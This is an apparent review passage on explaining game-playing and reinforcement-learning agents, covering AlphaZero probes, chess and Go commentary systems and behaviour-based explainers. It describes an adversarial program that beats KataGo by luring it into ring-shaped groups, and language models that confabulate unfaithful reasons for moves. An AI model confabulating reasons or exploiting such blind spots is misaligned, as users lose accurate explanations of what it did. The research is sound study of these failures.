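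Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for these patterns in an AlphaZero-style agent. They used probes and also tested its play on boards where it would lose unless it used the bridge or a similar pattern correctly. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests. The probes could also detect cells that are not worth filling, though less well than the other patterns. Yet in 25% of the tests with such cells, the agent played a move that could not affect the game.

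The network may represent dead cells but not use the information. Training may also give the agent no incentive to use it, because only winning is rewarded and a wasted move in a decided game doesn't change the result. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the representation to see whether the moves changed, so their results don't show which explanation is right. In either case, an explainer that found dead cells with a probe and wrote "it avoids moves that achieve nothing" would mislead its reader.

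The agent's scores on the tests of play began to rise before the probes' scores on its network did. The tree search seems to have found the patterns first, and the network learned them later by imitating it. For part of its training, then, the agent played as if it had a concept that its network barely represented.

### KataGo and the ring-shaped group

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Explaining KataGo's defensive moves by saying that it knows a group is in danger is badly wrong in some positions. The explanation seems natural because KataGo protects its groups well enough to beat top professionals.

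*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million steps per move. The program is otherwise weak enough that human amateurs beat it.

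For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. So an explainer with access to this estimate would have told the listener that KataGo was winning, and the listener would have had no reason to doubt it. Yet people can understand the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games.

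It isn't clear what the network computes instead of the danger. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with an almost identical one in which a single stone breaks the ring. A few parts of layer 26 reacted very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. This suggests where to look for the cause of the error but doesn't establish what the cause is.

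KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The rings had different shapes, all easy for a person to handle. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes David Wu, who created KataGo, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Similarly, "it knows when a group is in danger" describes KataGo well in ordinary games but fails when an opponent looks for exceptions.

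### Teaching grandmasters without words

All these studies started from concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. From AlphaZero's search they took the line it preferred and a worse line that it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

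vᵀz⁺_t ≥ vᵀz⁻_t at every step t

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line. Such a vector points towards something that is more present in the preferred line throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Most of these vectors are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether each concept was *teachable*. They collected other positions that fit the concept's vector. For the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

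The second filter, for *novelty*, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The filter only compares vectors in AlphaZero's network, so a person might still know the idea under another name.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

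| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they chose AlphaZero's move, which counted as solving the puzzle, in 13 of 52 puzzles in the first round and 24 of 51 in the second. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the second round, or from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

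One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The participant developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. This apparently pointless detour matters several moves later, when White can sacrifice the queen. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king, and if the pawn weren't there, White would be lost instead of better.

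A club player can follow that verbal explanation. The concept that this puzzle shares with others is harder to explain. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical motifs to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, which would fit a large share of good chess. They warn that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

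No group in the study received descriptions instead of examples, so it doesn't show that words would have failed. It suggests that an explainer should be specific about the position and cautious about the general idea. The explainer could say what the pawn on h6 changes, then show a few other positions that fit the same vector, without forcing a familiar label onto them. It is unknown whether this would help anyone below grandmaster level. The researchers chose their participants because they expected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could pick up such concepts. A club player who sees only the moves may well conclude that AlphaZero wasted a move with its bishop.

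## Commentary on chess and Go engines

A club player can understand AlphaZero's bishop detour only after someone explains it in words. Since 2018, researchers have built programs that write such commentary for chess and Go, usually by combining an engine with a language model. Some of the text comes from the engine and the rest from the language model, so it helps to check what information the program had before asking whether a comment is faithful.

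### From human annotators to engine tags

In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to comment on chess moves, using about 298,000 moves that players on the website GameKnot had commented on in their own games. The network received the move and a list of the attacks by and on the moved piece. The chess engine Stockfish contributed only two numbers, its evaluations before and after the move. These evaluations made the output more like human comments only when the comment judged the quality of the move.

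About 31% of the human comments gave a plan or a reason for the move, which is what a puzzled player most wants to read. Jhamtani and colleagues left these comments out because they varied too much for a model to learn.

In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) built a neural engine and gave their text models its internal representation of the board, its estimates of the winning chances, its preferred alternative to the move, and its plan, a line of future moves that it predicted by playing against itself. But the models still learned to reproduce human comments on human moves, so they learned which engine signals tend to accompany which remarks. The training didn't penalise them for giving a reason that the engine didn't have. Zang, Yu and Wan also continued to train the engine while it learned to support the writing, so the engine behind the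 finished commentary is not quite the original.

*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) connects the engine to the language model more simply, and each part of the text is easy to trace to its source. During training, helper models extracted tags, such as "mistake" or a suggested move, from each human comment, and the language model learned to write comments that fit the tags. For a new move, the tags came from the chess engine Leela. If Leela estimated White's chance of winning at 60% after the best move and 35% after the move played, the 25-point difference determined the quality tag.

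Leela thus supplied a verdict and a better move, and the language model made up the reasons. In one published example, the program correctly marked a move as good, but its comment included the false claim that White "can't move an R on the open file". Crowdworkers who had passed a small chess test preferred the tagged comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' model at least 72% of the time. The figure was only 54% to 59% against a version given the position but no tags, from 100 comparisons for each type of comment. Some crowdworkers also disagreed with accurate verdicts, so their preferences are a poor guide even to whether a comment is right about chess.

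### Telling the language model which concepts a move affects

A few years later, language models could write fluent chess prose without special training, but they often referred to illegal moves or to pieces that weren't on the board. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to prevent this by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o which concepts a move affects according to Leela.

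Their concepts come from Stockfish 8, the old version with handmade features, and include material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). The researchers had Stockfish 8 score 200,000 positions for each concept. They kept the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest, and fitted a linear classifier that separates the two groups using Leela's activations at the last layer before its outputs. This gives a vector **v** for each concept. If **z** is Leela's activation before a move and **z′** its activation afterwards, the move changes the concept's score by

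Δ = **v**·**z′** − **v**·**z**

GPT-4o's prompt contains the concepts that change most, the engine's evaluation, a few sample comments, and a list of every attack on an opponent's piece.

In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. Without help, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the move avoids exchanges. With the engine's evaluation added, it described a nonexistent threat to capture a rook. The concept ranking then put pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety at the top, and GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3. GPT-4o added the claim about the queen's support to a topic that came from Leela's activations.

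Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves without being told which method had produced which. Kim and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comments | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on GameKnot | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Jhamtani and colleagues' model | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
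| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The oldest model is the most correct because it writes comments like "Black moves his queen to a safe square". The full system's comments are nearly as correct and three times as long, which is a real achievement. But its improvement over GPT-4o alone is uneven. The rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20, and some of that may be due to the list of attacks. The rate of misunderstandings of long-term advantages stayed at 0.28, even though concepts such as king safety and passed pawns should have helped most there.

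GPT-4o does use such hints. On puzzles with a checkmate in one move, it found the mate 56% of the time unaided and 74% of the time when told there was one.

It is less clear that the concepts explain why Leela chooses a move. The ranking shows what changes in Leela's representation after any move, good or bad. A pointless check might change the king safety score most, even if Leela would never play it. To learn why Leela prefers a move, the researchers would have to compare it with the alternatives, or alter a concept inside the network and see whether the preference changes. The moves in this experiment also came from games between GameKnot members, not from Leela.

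The list of concepts is also short. It omits forks and open files because the researchers had too few labelled positions for them. Both candidate reasons for the club player's rook move are therefore missing from the list, so if either appeared in the commentary, GPT-4o would have added it.

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic grader. A language model sees the comment and the engine's evaluation and rates four qualities from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability *p* that the grader assigns to each:

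score = Σ s × p(s), for s = 1 to 5

The grader scores each comment on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not on correctness, so a mistaken comment could score well if it is relevant, complete and clearly written. Each score is an average weighted by probability. If the grader gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, the score is 4.3. These scores correlated with the players' ratings at between 0.40 and 0.56.

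### QUEEN: a language model connected to Leela's layers

Giving the language model only a list of concept names discards most of the information in Leela's activations. QUEEN, the model by Bhaskar and colleagues that plays chess and explains its own moves, instead connects a small language model to Leela's network at sixteen points. Leela's early layers feed the language model's early layers, and Leela's late layers feed its later ones.

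The connections use a technique called cross-attention. At each one, the language model's activation **h** for the current word produces a query **q**. Leela's activation for each square *i* produces a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight aᵢ of that square, and the weighted sum of the values is added to the language model's activation:

**h** ← **h** + tanh(g) Σ aᵢ**v**ᵢ

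When the model is about to write about the black king, for example, the squares around the king could get most of the weight. The number g starts at zero, so the added term is also zero and the language model at first works as it would without Leela. As training changes g, the language model gradually starts to use Leela's information.

At first the language model can't interpret any of these values, so Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connections on questions that a program can answer exactly. They went through four stages:

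| Stage | Example question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
| Pieces later | After the bishop goes to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves later | After the pawn goes to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 96.07% |

The questions about later positions involve up to eight moves. During these stages, the researchers trained only the connections and some new symbols for squares and pieces, leaving both original networks unchanged.

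This training shows that the language model can extract the board position and the consequences of moves from Leela's activations, which is different from learning to report Leela's reasons. Somebody with a chess set could answer every one of the training questions without Leela, and none of them is about which move Leela would choose or what that choice depends on.

### Learning from its own analysis

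To teach the model what an explanation looks like, the researchers next had GPT-5.6-Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions. They kept about 8,600 after removing those that recommended illegal or bad moves. The first version trained on these was rated 1782 Elo, the usual measure of playing strength in chess. It wrote fluently but still suggested illegal moves.

To improve it, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the following procedure seven times:

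1. The model explains a position and proposes three promising moves. If all three are mistakes according to Stockfish, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If it goes wrong in one of those positions, the procedure starts again from there, because that position is a better place to learn from.
4. Otherwise, a second language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the first position. Its instructions forbid it to add anything.
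5. If the new explanation's line of moves is better than the old one's, according to Stockfish, it goes into the training data for the next version.

The idea comes from how a game engine that searches ahead evaluates a position by looking at what follows from each move, but here the results passed back are paragraphs as well as numbers. After training, the model can produce in one pass an analysis that previously took four. Successive versions were rated 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697, and the last rating is close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess. Each rating is based on only 32 games, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 may be chance.

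Stockfish selects the training examples by their moves and can't assess whether a paragraph gives a sensible reason for a move. If an early version wrongly calls something a pin but gives a good line of moves, the error can pass through the combining step and into the next version. Bhaskar and colleagues think this is why QUEEN's use of chess concepts lags behind its play.

### What QUEEN's scores measure

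Bhaskar and colleagues judge an explanation by its accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They measure *accuracy*, the strength of the recommended moves, by the rating. *Substantiation* is the quality of the principal variation that QUEEN gives for its move. In 1,000 puzzles, 68.8% of QUEEN's variations contained no mistake, a slightly higher share than for GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro. In 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's share was 66.6%.

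GPT-5.6-Sol scored the explanations, including its own, for *coherence* on a scale from 1 to 5, with Stockfish's analysis for reference. QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 3.51 for the choice of lines to discuss. For the use of concepts such as forks and outposts, QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol may favour its own way of writing about chess, but QUEEN's low score for concepts is also what one would expect from the way it learned.

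All three scores compare the explanation with good chess rather than with the process that chose the move. Substantiation currently measures whether Stockfish evaluates the principal variation favourably, but a small change could make it a test of faithfulness. A principal variation is a prediction about QUEEN's own behaviour, so one could play the expected reply and see whether QUEEN continues with the predicted move.

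### Whose decision does QUEEN explain?

In the first example, with the club player, the engine chose the rook move and a separate language model explained it. QUEEN both chooses the move and explains it, so the explanation is of its own choice, even though much of its chess knowledge comes from Leela.

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might simply copy Leela's preferred move and make up a reason for it, so they compared the two systems' choices in 1,000 positions where at least five moves were almost equally good. QUEEN picked Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and something else in 14.7%. The two would presumably agree more often in positions with one clearly best move.

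This rules out simple copying. A reader who takes QUEEN's text as an explanation of Leela's play will therefore often read an argument for a move Leela didn't choose. Even when both choose the same move, QUEEN's explanation may not match how Leela chose it.

The disagreement with Leela also does not show that QUEEN's text explains QUEEN's own choice. The model writes its prose before it fills in the final recommendation, so the reasons could influence the choice. But the network could also settle the choice before writing the first sentence, then write prose to fit it. The disagreement would be the same in either case. Changing a reason halfway through the text and checking whether the recommendation also changes would help to distinguish the two.

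Leela's activations are important to the result. When the researchers replaced them with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the first version found a good move in only 9.7% of the puzzles, down from 73.9%. The wording of the reasons seems to depend on something else. In another experiment, the first explanations came from templates based on Stockfish's old handmade features instead of from GPT-5.6-Sol. That model reached 2497 after three rounds of improvement, against 2346 for the original at the same stage. So a model can start from either of two different sources of chess prose and reach strong play, and its good moves alone don't show that either source describes how it chooses them.

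A club player who only wants to learn chess may not mind any of this. It becomes a problem when the player wants to know why a different engine made a particular move, or when someone uses QUEEN's explanations to decide whether to trust Leela.

### Are an engine's words enough?

An explainer that gets only an engine's written output may lack information that a good comment needs. Harini, Singh and colleagues measured this loss in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (2026), using two versions of a language model that can query Leela about the current position or one that would arise after a possible move. Both versions receive Leela's top moves as text, with their probabilities and values. The full version, LLAMIA, also receives 32 vectors that a small network computes from Leela's second-to-last layer, and it processes them as if they were words.

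The paper calls the difference in performance between the two versions *verbalization debt*. In commentary on whole games, a language-model judge gave LLAMIA 0.75 and the text-only version 0.40. The content of the extra vectors mattered, not only the additional room they gave the model to compute. When vectors from a general board encoder replaced Leela's in the same 32 places, the score was only 0.29, and shuffling LLAMIA's vectors removed most of their benefit.

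The two versions also learned to use Leela differently. In 40% of commentary episodes, LLAMIA mainly tried out a move, queried Leela on the resulting position and compared the two outputs. The text-only version mostly adopted Leela's top recommendation, whatever the task. Trying alternatives is promising for explanation because it can show how Leela's evaluation would change if the position were different. A comment that reports such a comparison has at least some basis in Leela's evaluations.

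Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the commentaries and favoured LLAMIA in 72.2% of their 180 judgements. It led by 1.7 points for strategic insight and 1.1 for accuracy. Harini and colleagues conclude that text can preserve what is happening on the board, but that explaining why a move is strong requires features that are lost when put into words.

That conclusion raises a difficulty for explanation, because LLAMIA's commentary is also text and will omit whatever in Leela's activations text cannot express. The results better fit a more modest reading, that Leela's standard printout omits useful information and a language model with access to the activations can put some of it into words. The players' higher marks for insight don't establish that this information made Leela prefer the move. LLAMIA's training rewarded commentary for scoring well on the evaluation, and neither the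 judge nor the players could see what made Leela prefer the move.

### Checking the comments against the board

Preferences and overall marks do little to show which statement in a comment is wrong. *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks comments piece by piece. It covers chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. It separates description (what just happened), analysis (why it matters or what may follow) and background (facts about players and past games), because each needs its own test.

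To measure *analytical faithfulness*, a language model splits the comment into small claims and notes the logical links between them. For example, "the rook controls the d-file, so Black's rook can't use it" contains two claims and one link. A second step checks each claim against the position. A link passes only if both claims hold and the first supports the second. The score is the share of claims and links that pass.

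Six general-purpose models averaged 0.246 across the five games. GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.439, while human commentary scored 0.78. The models' longest chains of correct reasoning were also short, although people's were not much longer, since good commentators tend to be brief. The models had little or no time to reason in this comparison. With the maximum reasoning time allowed, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score rose from 0.206 to 0.532 on a sample of chess and Go positions, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's rose only from 0.235 to 0.246.

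The low scores are a reason to be wary of commentary written without an engine, but their exact values are uncertain because a language model did the checking. It agreed with human annotators on 81% of the judgements about claims and links, which is enough to detect a gap between 0.25 and 0.78 but not to rank two models with similar scores.

The name of the measure is also misleading, because it tests whether a comment is true of the game, whereas a faithful explanation must be true of the agent. "The rook takes over the open file" may be true on the club player's board but unrelated to why the engine chose the move. A faithful comment can also fail the test. For example, KataGo sometimes ignores a ring-shaped group that its opponent is about to capture. The comment "it plays elsewhere because the group is safe" would fail because the group is not safe. Yet something like that belief, as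 far as a network can have one, may be what led to the move, in which case the test would reject the most informative part of the explanation.

Checking an explanation's factual claims is still worthwhile. An explainer that misstates where the pieces are is unlikely to be right about anything subtler, and a non-expert may not notice the error.

### LoGos: good Go moves with doubtful explanations

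Go has less written commentary than chess for language models to learn from. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LoGos, which gets around this by turning an engine's output into text. The researchers used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions and put the results into a fixed template. Each text states whose turn it is, lists several moves with their likely continuations, identifies the best one and gives a winning chance. They trained a general language model on these texts, 100,000 human comments, and long worked solutions from mathematics and programming.

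Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote out its reasoning in its own way and received a reward for the result. If it chose KataGo's top move, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.1 × 10e / (1 + 10e)

where e is the error in its estimate of the winning chance. An estimate that is off by 10 percentage points (e = 0.1) gives a reward of 0.95. KataGo's second and third choices start from 0.8 and its fourth to tenth from 0.6, with a further deduction for moves that are much worse than the best. The text before the move earns nothing by itself, whether it is right or wrong.

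The larger version of LoGos picked one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, slightly more often than a program that imitates top human players. Ma and colleagues asked strong amateurs to examine 226 of LoGos's answers. The amateurs accepted 218 of the moves (96.5%), but of the explanations for those 218 moves, they judged 121 correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong.

Some of the wrong explanations misused Go terms, of which there are more than 600. The ambiguous ones included phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fits many opening moves and gives the reader almost no information. One would expect these problems from the reward, because it makes text that helps the model find the move more common but can leave text that has no effect on the move unchanged, even when it is false.

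The finished LoGos model plays without KataGo, so its text explains its own move rather than KataGo's. A wrong explanation can still be faithful, since LoGos may have chosen a good move partly because of a false idea about the position. The amateurs could judge only whether the explanation was right about Go.

### Atari, sente and the position of one stone

Chen and colleagues come closer to this question by testing LoGos on pairs of nearly identical positions and examining its use of a term together with its preference for a move. A threat to capture (atari) doesn't always force a reply (sente), because a player may give up two stones to take a more valuable point elsewhere.

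Chen and colleagues used this to build three kinds of position, each with a candidate move A and an alternative B:

- In X, move A is atari and the opponent must respond, so A and B are about equally good.
- Y is the same board with one stone in a different place. Move A is no longer atari, and it is much worse than B.
- In Z, which is a separate set of 500 positions, A is atari but the opponent can afford to ignore it, so B is again much better.

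A model that merely associates a crowded group of stones with the word "atari" will treat X and Y alike, which would explain why LoGos got only 14.6% of these pairs right. It correctly rejected the label for B on both boards in 91.8% of pairs, so it wasn't calling everything atari. In X and Z, where A is atari, it recognised this less often when the threatened group was larger (69.8% of the time for two stones and 58.0% for five or more). Larger groups require it to track more of the surrounding empty points.

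Missing information can't explain these errors, because Chen and colleagues' version of LoGos received both the list of moves and a grid showing every stone. Ma and colleagues had found that LoGos loses track of the board in long games when it receives only the list, and that adding the grid largely solves the problem. However, Chen and colleagues' version had additional training, so the original LoGos might not make all the same mistakes.

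The label also went together with the model's preference. In the cases where LoGos gave one of the two moves a winning chance above 50% and the other a chance below it, it preferred A this often:

| Position | When it labelled A atari | When it used another label |
|---|---|---|
| X: A is atari and about as good as B | 96.0% | 40.9% |
| Y: A is not atari and much worse | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Z: A is atari but much worse | 73.1% | 26.3% |

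The pattern is the same in all three rows, whether the label is right or wrong and whether the threat matters or not. It is based on few positions, because LoGos usually gave both moves a chance near 0% or both near 100%. In Y, the 90.8% comes from about 65 positions and the 50.0% from about 22.

The results for Y are the most troublesome for a listener. A beginner would find the false label convincing, because threatening a capture sounds like a good reason for a move. A grader would easily catch the error by checking the board, but would miss it by checking only whether the reason fits the preference.

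It is unclear whether the label causes the preference, since the same misreading of the board could produce both. But LoGos writes the term before the winning chance, so the word itself could also raise the estimate. A simple test would be to replace "atari" with another term before the model writes the number and see whether the number falls.

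## Explainers that only watch the agent's behaviour

Chess and Go engines output evaluations and lines of play, but a robot controlled by a neural network usually shows only its actions, and outsiders often have no access to the network. An explainer must then use a record of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, to work out why the agent acts as it does.

Such a record can't settle the question. Suppose it omits only ten of the states the agent could encounter, each with four possible actions. Then 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, agree with everything the explainer has seen. Different processes can also produce the same policy, as the three Nim programs did. The explainer has to get the rest of its account from another source, and the choice of source matters a great deal.

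### Reasons borrowed from human players

One source of explanations is what people say when they do the same task. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and tried this on the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected real explanations from people playing the same game. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move while they said aloud why they had made it. Software transcribed their words, and the players corrected the transcripts. This produced more than 2,000 examples, each pairing a move with the player's reason for it.

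The researchers then trained a neural network of the kind used to translate between languages. It took in a string of symbols for the objects on the board, followed by the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives, and produced a sentence such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

This training teaches the network what a person would say after such a move, regardless of why the agent chose it. Ehsan and colleagues write that their rationales do not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process, and they accept this loss of accuracy to get quick explanations that non-experts can follow. In their studies of how people perceived the rationales, human players made the frog's moves, so the rationales were not explaining an AI's decisions.

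One version of the explainer received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, because an agent trained by Q-learning can play well with such a limited view. Another received the whole board, and participants preferred its more detailed rationales. The extra context makes the rationales more plausible but possibly less faithful, because if the agent sees only the nearby squares, they can mention a truck that it had no way of detecting.

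### A decision tree between the agent and the language model

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ties its explanations more closely to the agent. The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a 20-room building. A medic treats victims, and an engineer clears rubble that may be hiding them. The researchers wrote three policies by hand. Under *Search*, the agents explore every room before doing anything else. Under *Rescue*, they clear rubble and treat victims as soon as they find them. Under *Fixed*, they walk a set route and ignore everything around them.

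The method has three steps:

1. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether a room still contains rubble, and each sequence of answers ends in an action. The first tree makes mistakes, which would lead it into states that the agent's own runs never reached. The training procedure therefore collects the agent's choices in those states too, and trains the tree again.
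2. For the state in question, it follows the tree from the first test to the action. The resulting path might be: room 1 explored, room 2 explored, room 3 unexplored, so go east.
3. A template turns the path into text. A language model receives this text and the action, along with a description of the task, a note on what such a path means and some example explanations, and then writes an explanation.

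The conditions the path omits can be as informative as those it includes. If rubble is visible but the path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the language model can infer that this agent prioritises exploration.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as using only observed states and actions. But the first step requires running the agent to see what it does in new states, so old recordings would not be enough. The tree also needs structured inputs, such as room numbers, and can't work directly from camera images.

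The researchers had written the policies, so they knew each agent's strategy and goal, and a program could generate a true explanation for every sample. The language model wrote three explanations, one with the tree path, one with sampled states and actions of the agent, and one with neither. GPT-4o compared these with the true explanation and ranked them on one criterion at a time. When GPT-4 explained the Rescue agents, the version with the path ranked first for correctness in 50% of 100 samples, compared with 29% and 21% for the other two.

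In the game Pac-Man, however, GPT-4's explanations ranked first for correctness more often with no behavioural information (40%) than with the path (32%). Ranking three explanations doesn't show whether the best one is good, so a human expert checked some of the search-and-rescue explanations.

### When the explainer's expectation replaces the agent's strategy

The most revealing part of this check used ambiguous states, in which Search and Rescue lead to the same action now but different actions at the next step. For example, an engineer who goes east could be heading for an unexplored room or a pile of rubble. The expert scored 20 explanations for each combination of policy and method. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the right strategy. The last column covers the Fixed agent, which the researchers tested separately.

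| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Rescue, ambiguous states | Search, ambiguous states | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from the decision tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Samples of states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 never identified the exploring agent's strategy. Its input included the information that the task involved victims and rubble, and it explained the agent's moves as if the agent were there to rescue people.

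A little probability theory shows why an ambiguous action leaves so much room for this. An ideal observer would update its beliefs about the strategy as follows:

P(Rescue | a) / P(Search | a) = [P(a | Rescue) / P(a | Search)] × [P(Rescue) / P(Search)]

The left side is the odds of Rescue against Search after seeing action a. If both strategies lead to the same action, the first factor on the right equals 1 and the odds don't change. An observer who starts out thinking Rescue is nine times as likely as Search will still think so after watching the engineer go east. The explanation then describes what the observer expected, although it reads like a description of the agent.

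Ambiguity can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 did no better when it received samples of the agent's other actions. A few cases of an engineer walking past rubble should have been enough to rule out Rescue. Either the samples contained too few of these cases, or GPT-4 failed to recognise what they meant. The tree, by contrast, had already reduced many observations to a few tests.

GPT-4 had no record of how the agent in the bottom row behaved, so these explanations were confabulations. Even so, 70% of them named the right strategy, because the agent happened to match the stereotype. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only rescuing agents, guessing would have looked like a fairly good method.

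A correct prediction can hide the same problem, as the results for the Fixed agent show. With samples of behaviour, GPT-4 predicted this agent's next action correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% when it was given the path. It detected that the agent kept moving north and south but almost never identified the set route the agent was following, so its correct predictions were usually based on the wrong reason.

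The 90% result is limited evidence. With the path, GPT-4 named the exploring agent's strategy, but it identified which room the agent was heading for in only 35% of the ambiguous cases. These figures come from small samples. The hand-written policies are priority rules, which a decision tree can copy easily, whereas a trained network may not follow any rule that fits in a short path. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so a current model might make much better use of the raw samples.

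Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, saw hints of a similar expectation in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Language models read the agent's last few moves and judged whether a proposed next action was right. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with the agent's actual choices 81% of the time and with a human reviewer's view of what was sensible 85% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models assume an agent will act optimally. However, the difference between the two agreement rates was not statistically significant across the four models tested, and the two weakest models showed the opposite pattern.

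Another of their observations supports the same conclusion. Near the end of a run, the agent keeps accelerating to the right until it reaches the top. The language models often expected it to accelerate left to avoid overshooting, even when they were given a longer history. Overshooting doesn't matter in this task, though slowing down near a target is usually sensible.

### Summarising a whole policy

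Listeners can't learn what an agent is generally like from explanations of single moves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to read many runs at once and describe the whole policy. The agents move around small grid worlds where they unlock doors or avoid lava and moving obstacles.

A rule-based program writes a caption for everything the agent sees and does, such as the location of a key or a left turn. The researchers collect these captions, along with the reward so far, from 50 complete runs. They then give them all to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the environment and instructions to summarise the agent's behaviour.

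It does this ten times, because the summaries vary. Another model turns each summary into a vector that represents its meaning. The program then averages the ten vectors and selects the summary whose vector is fifth closest to the average. The fifth is a compromise, because the closest summaries tend to be full of general statements and the most distant ones include details that apply only to particular situations. This procedure does not check whether the selected summary is true.

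To check the content, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who train such agents. Three of them watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers divided all the summaries into separate points and calculated two scores:

- *Recall* is the share of the expert's points that also appear in the SySLLM summary.
- *Precision* is the share of SySLLM's points that the expert had also made or accepted when shown them afterwards.

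A partial match counts as half a match. If an expert made six points, and four matched fully and one partly, recall would be 4.5/6 = 0.75. Recall averaged 0.814 and precision 0.819 across six agents. Recall was lowest (0.687) for an agent that headed efficiently for the key and the door, and highest (0.914) for one that had to find its way past walls.

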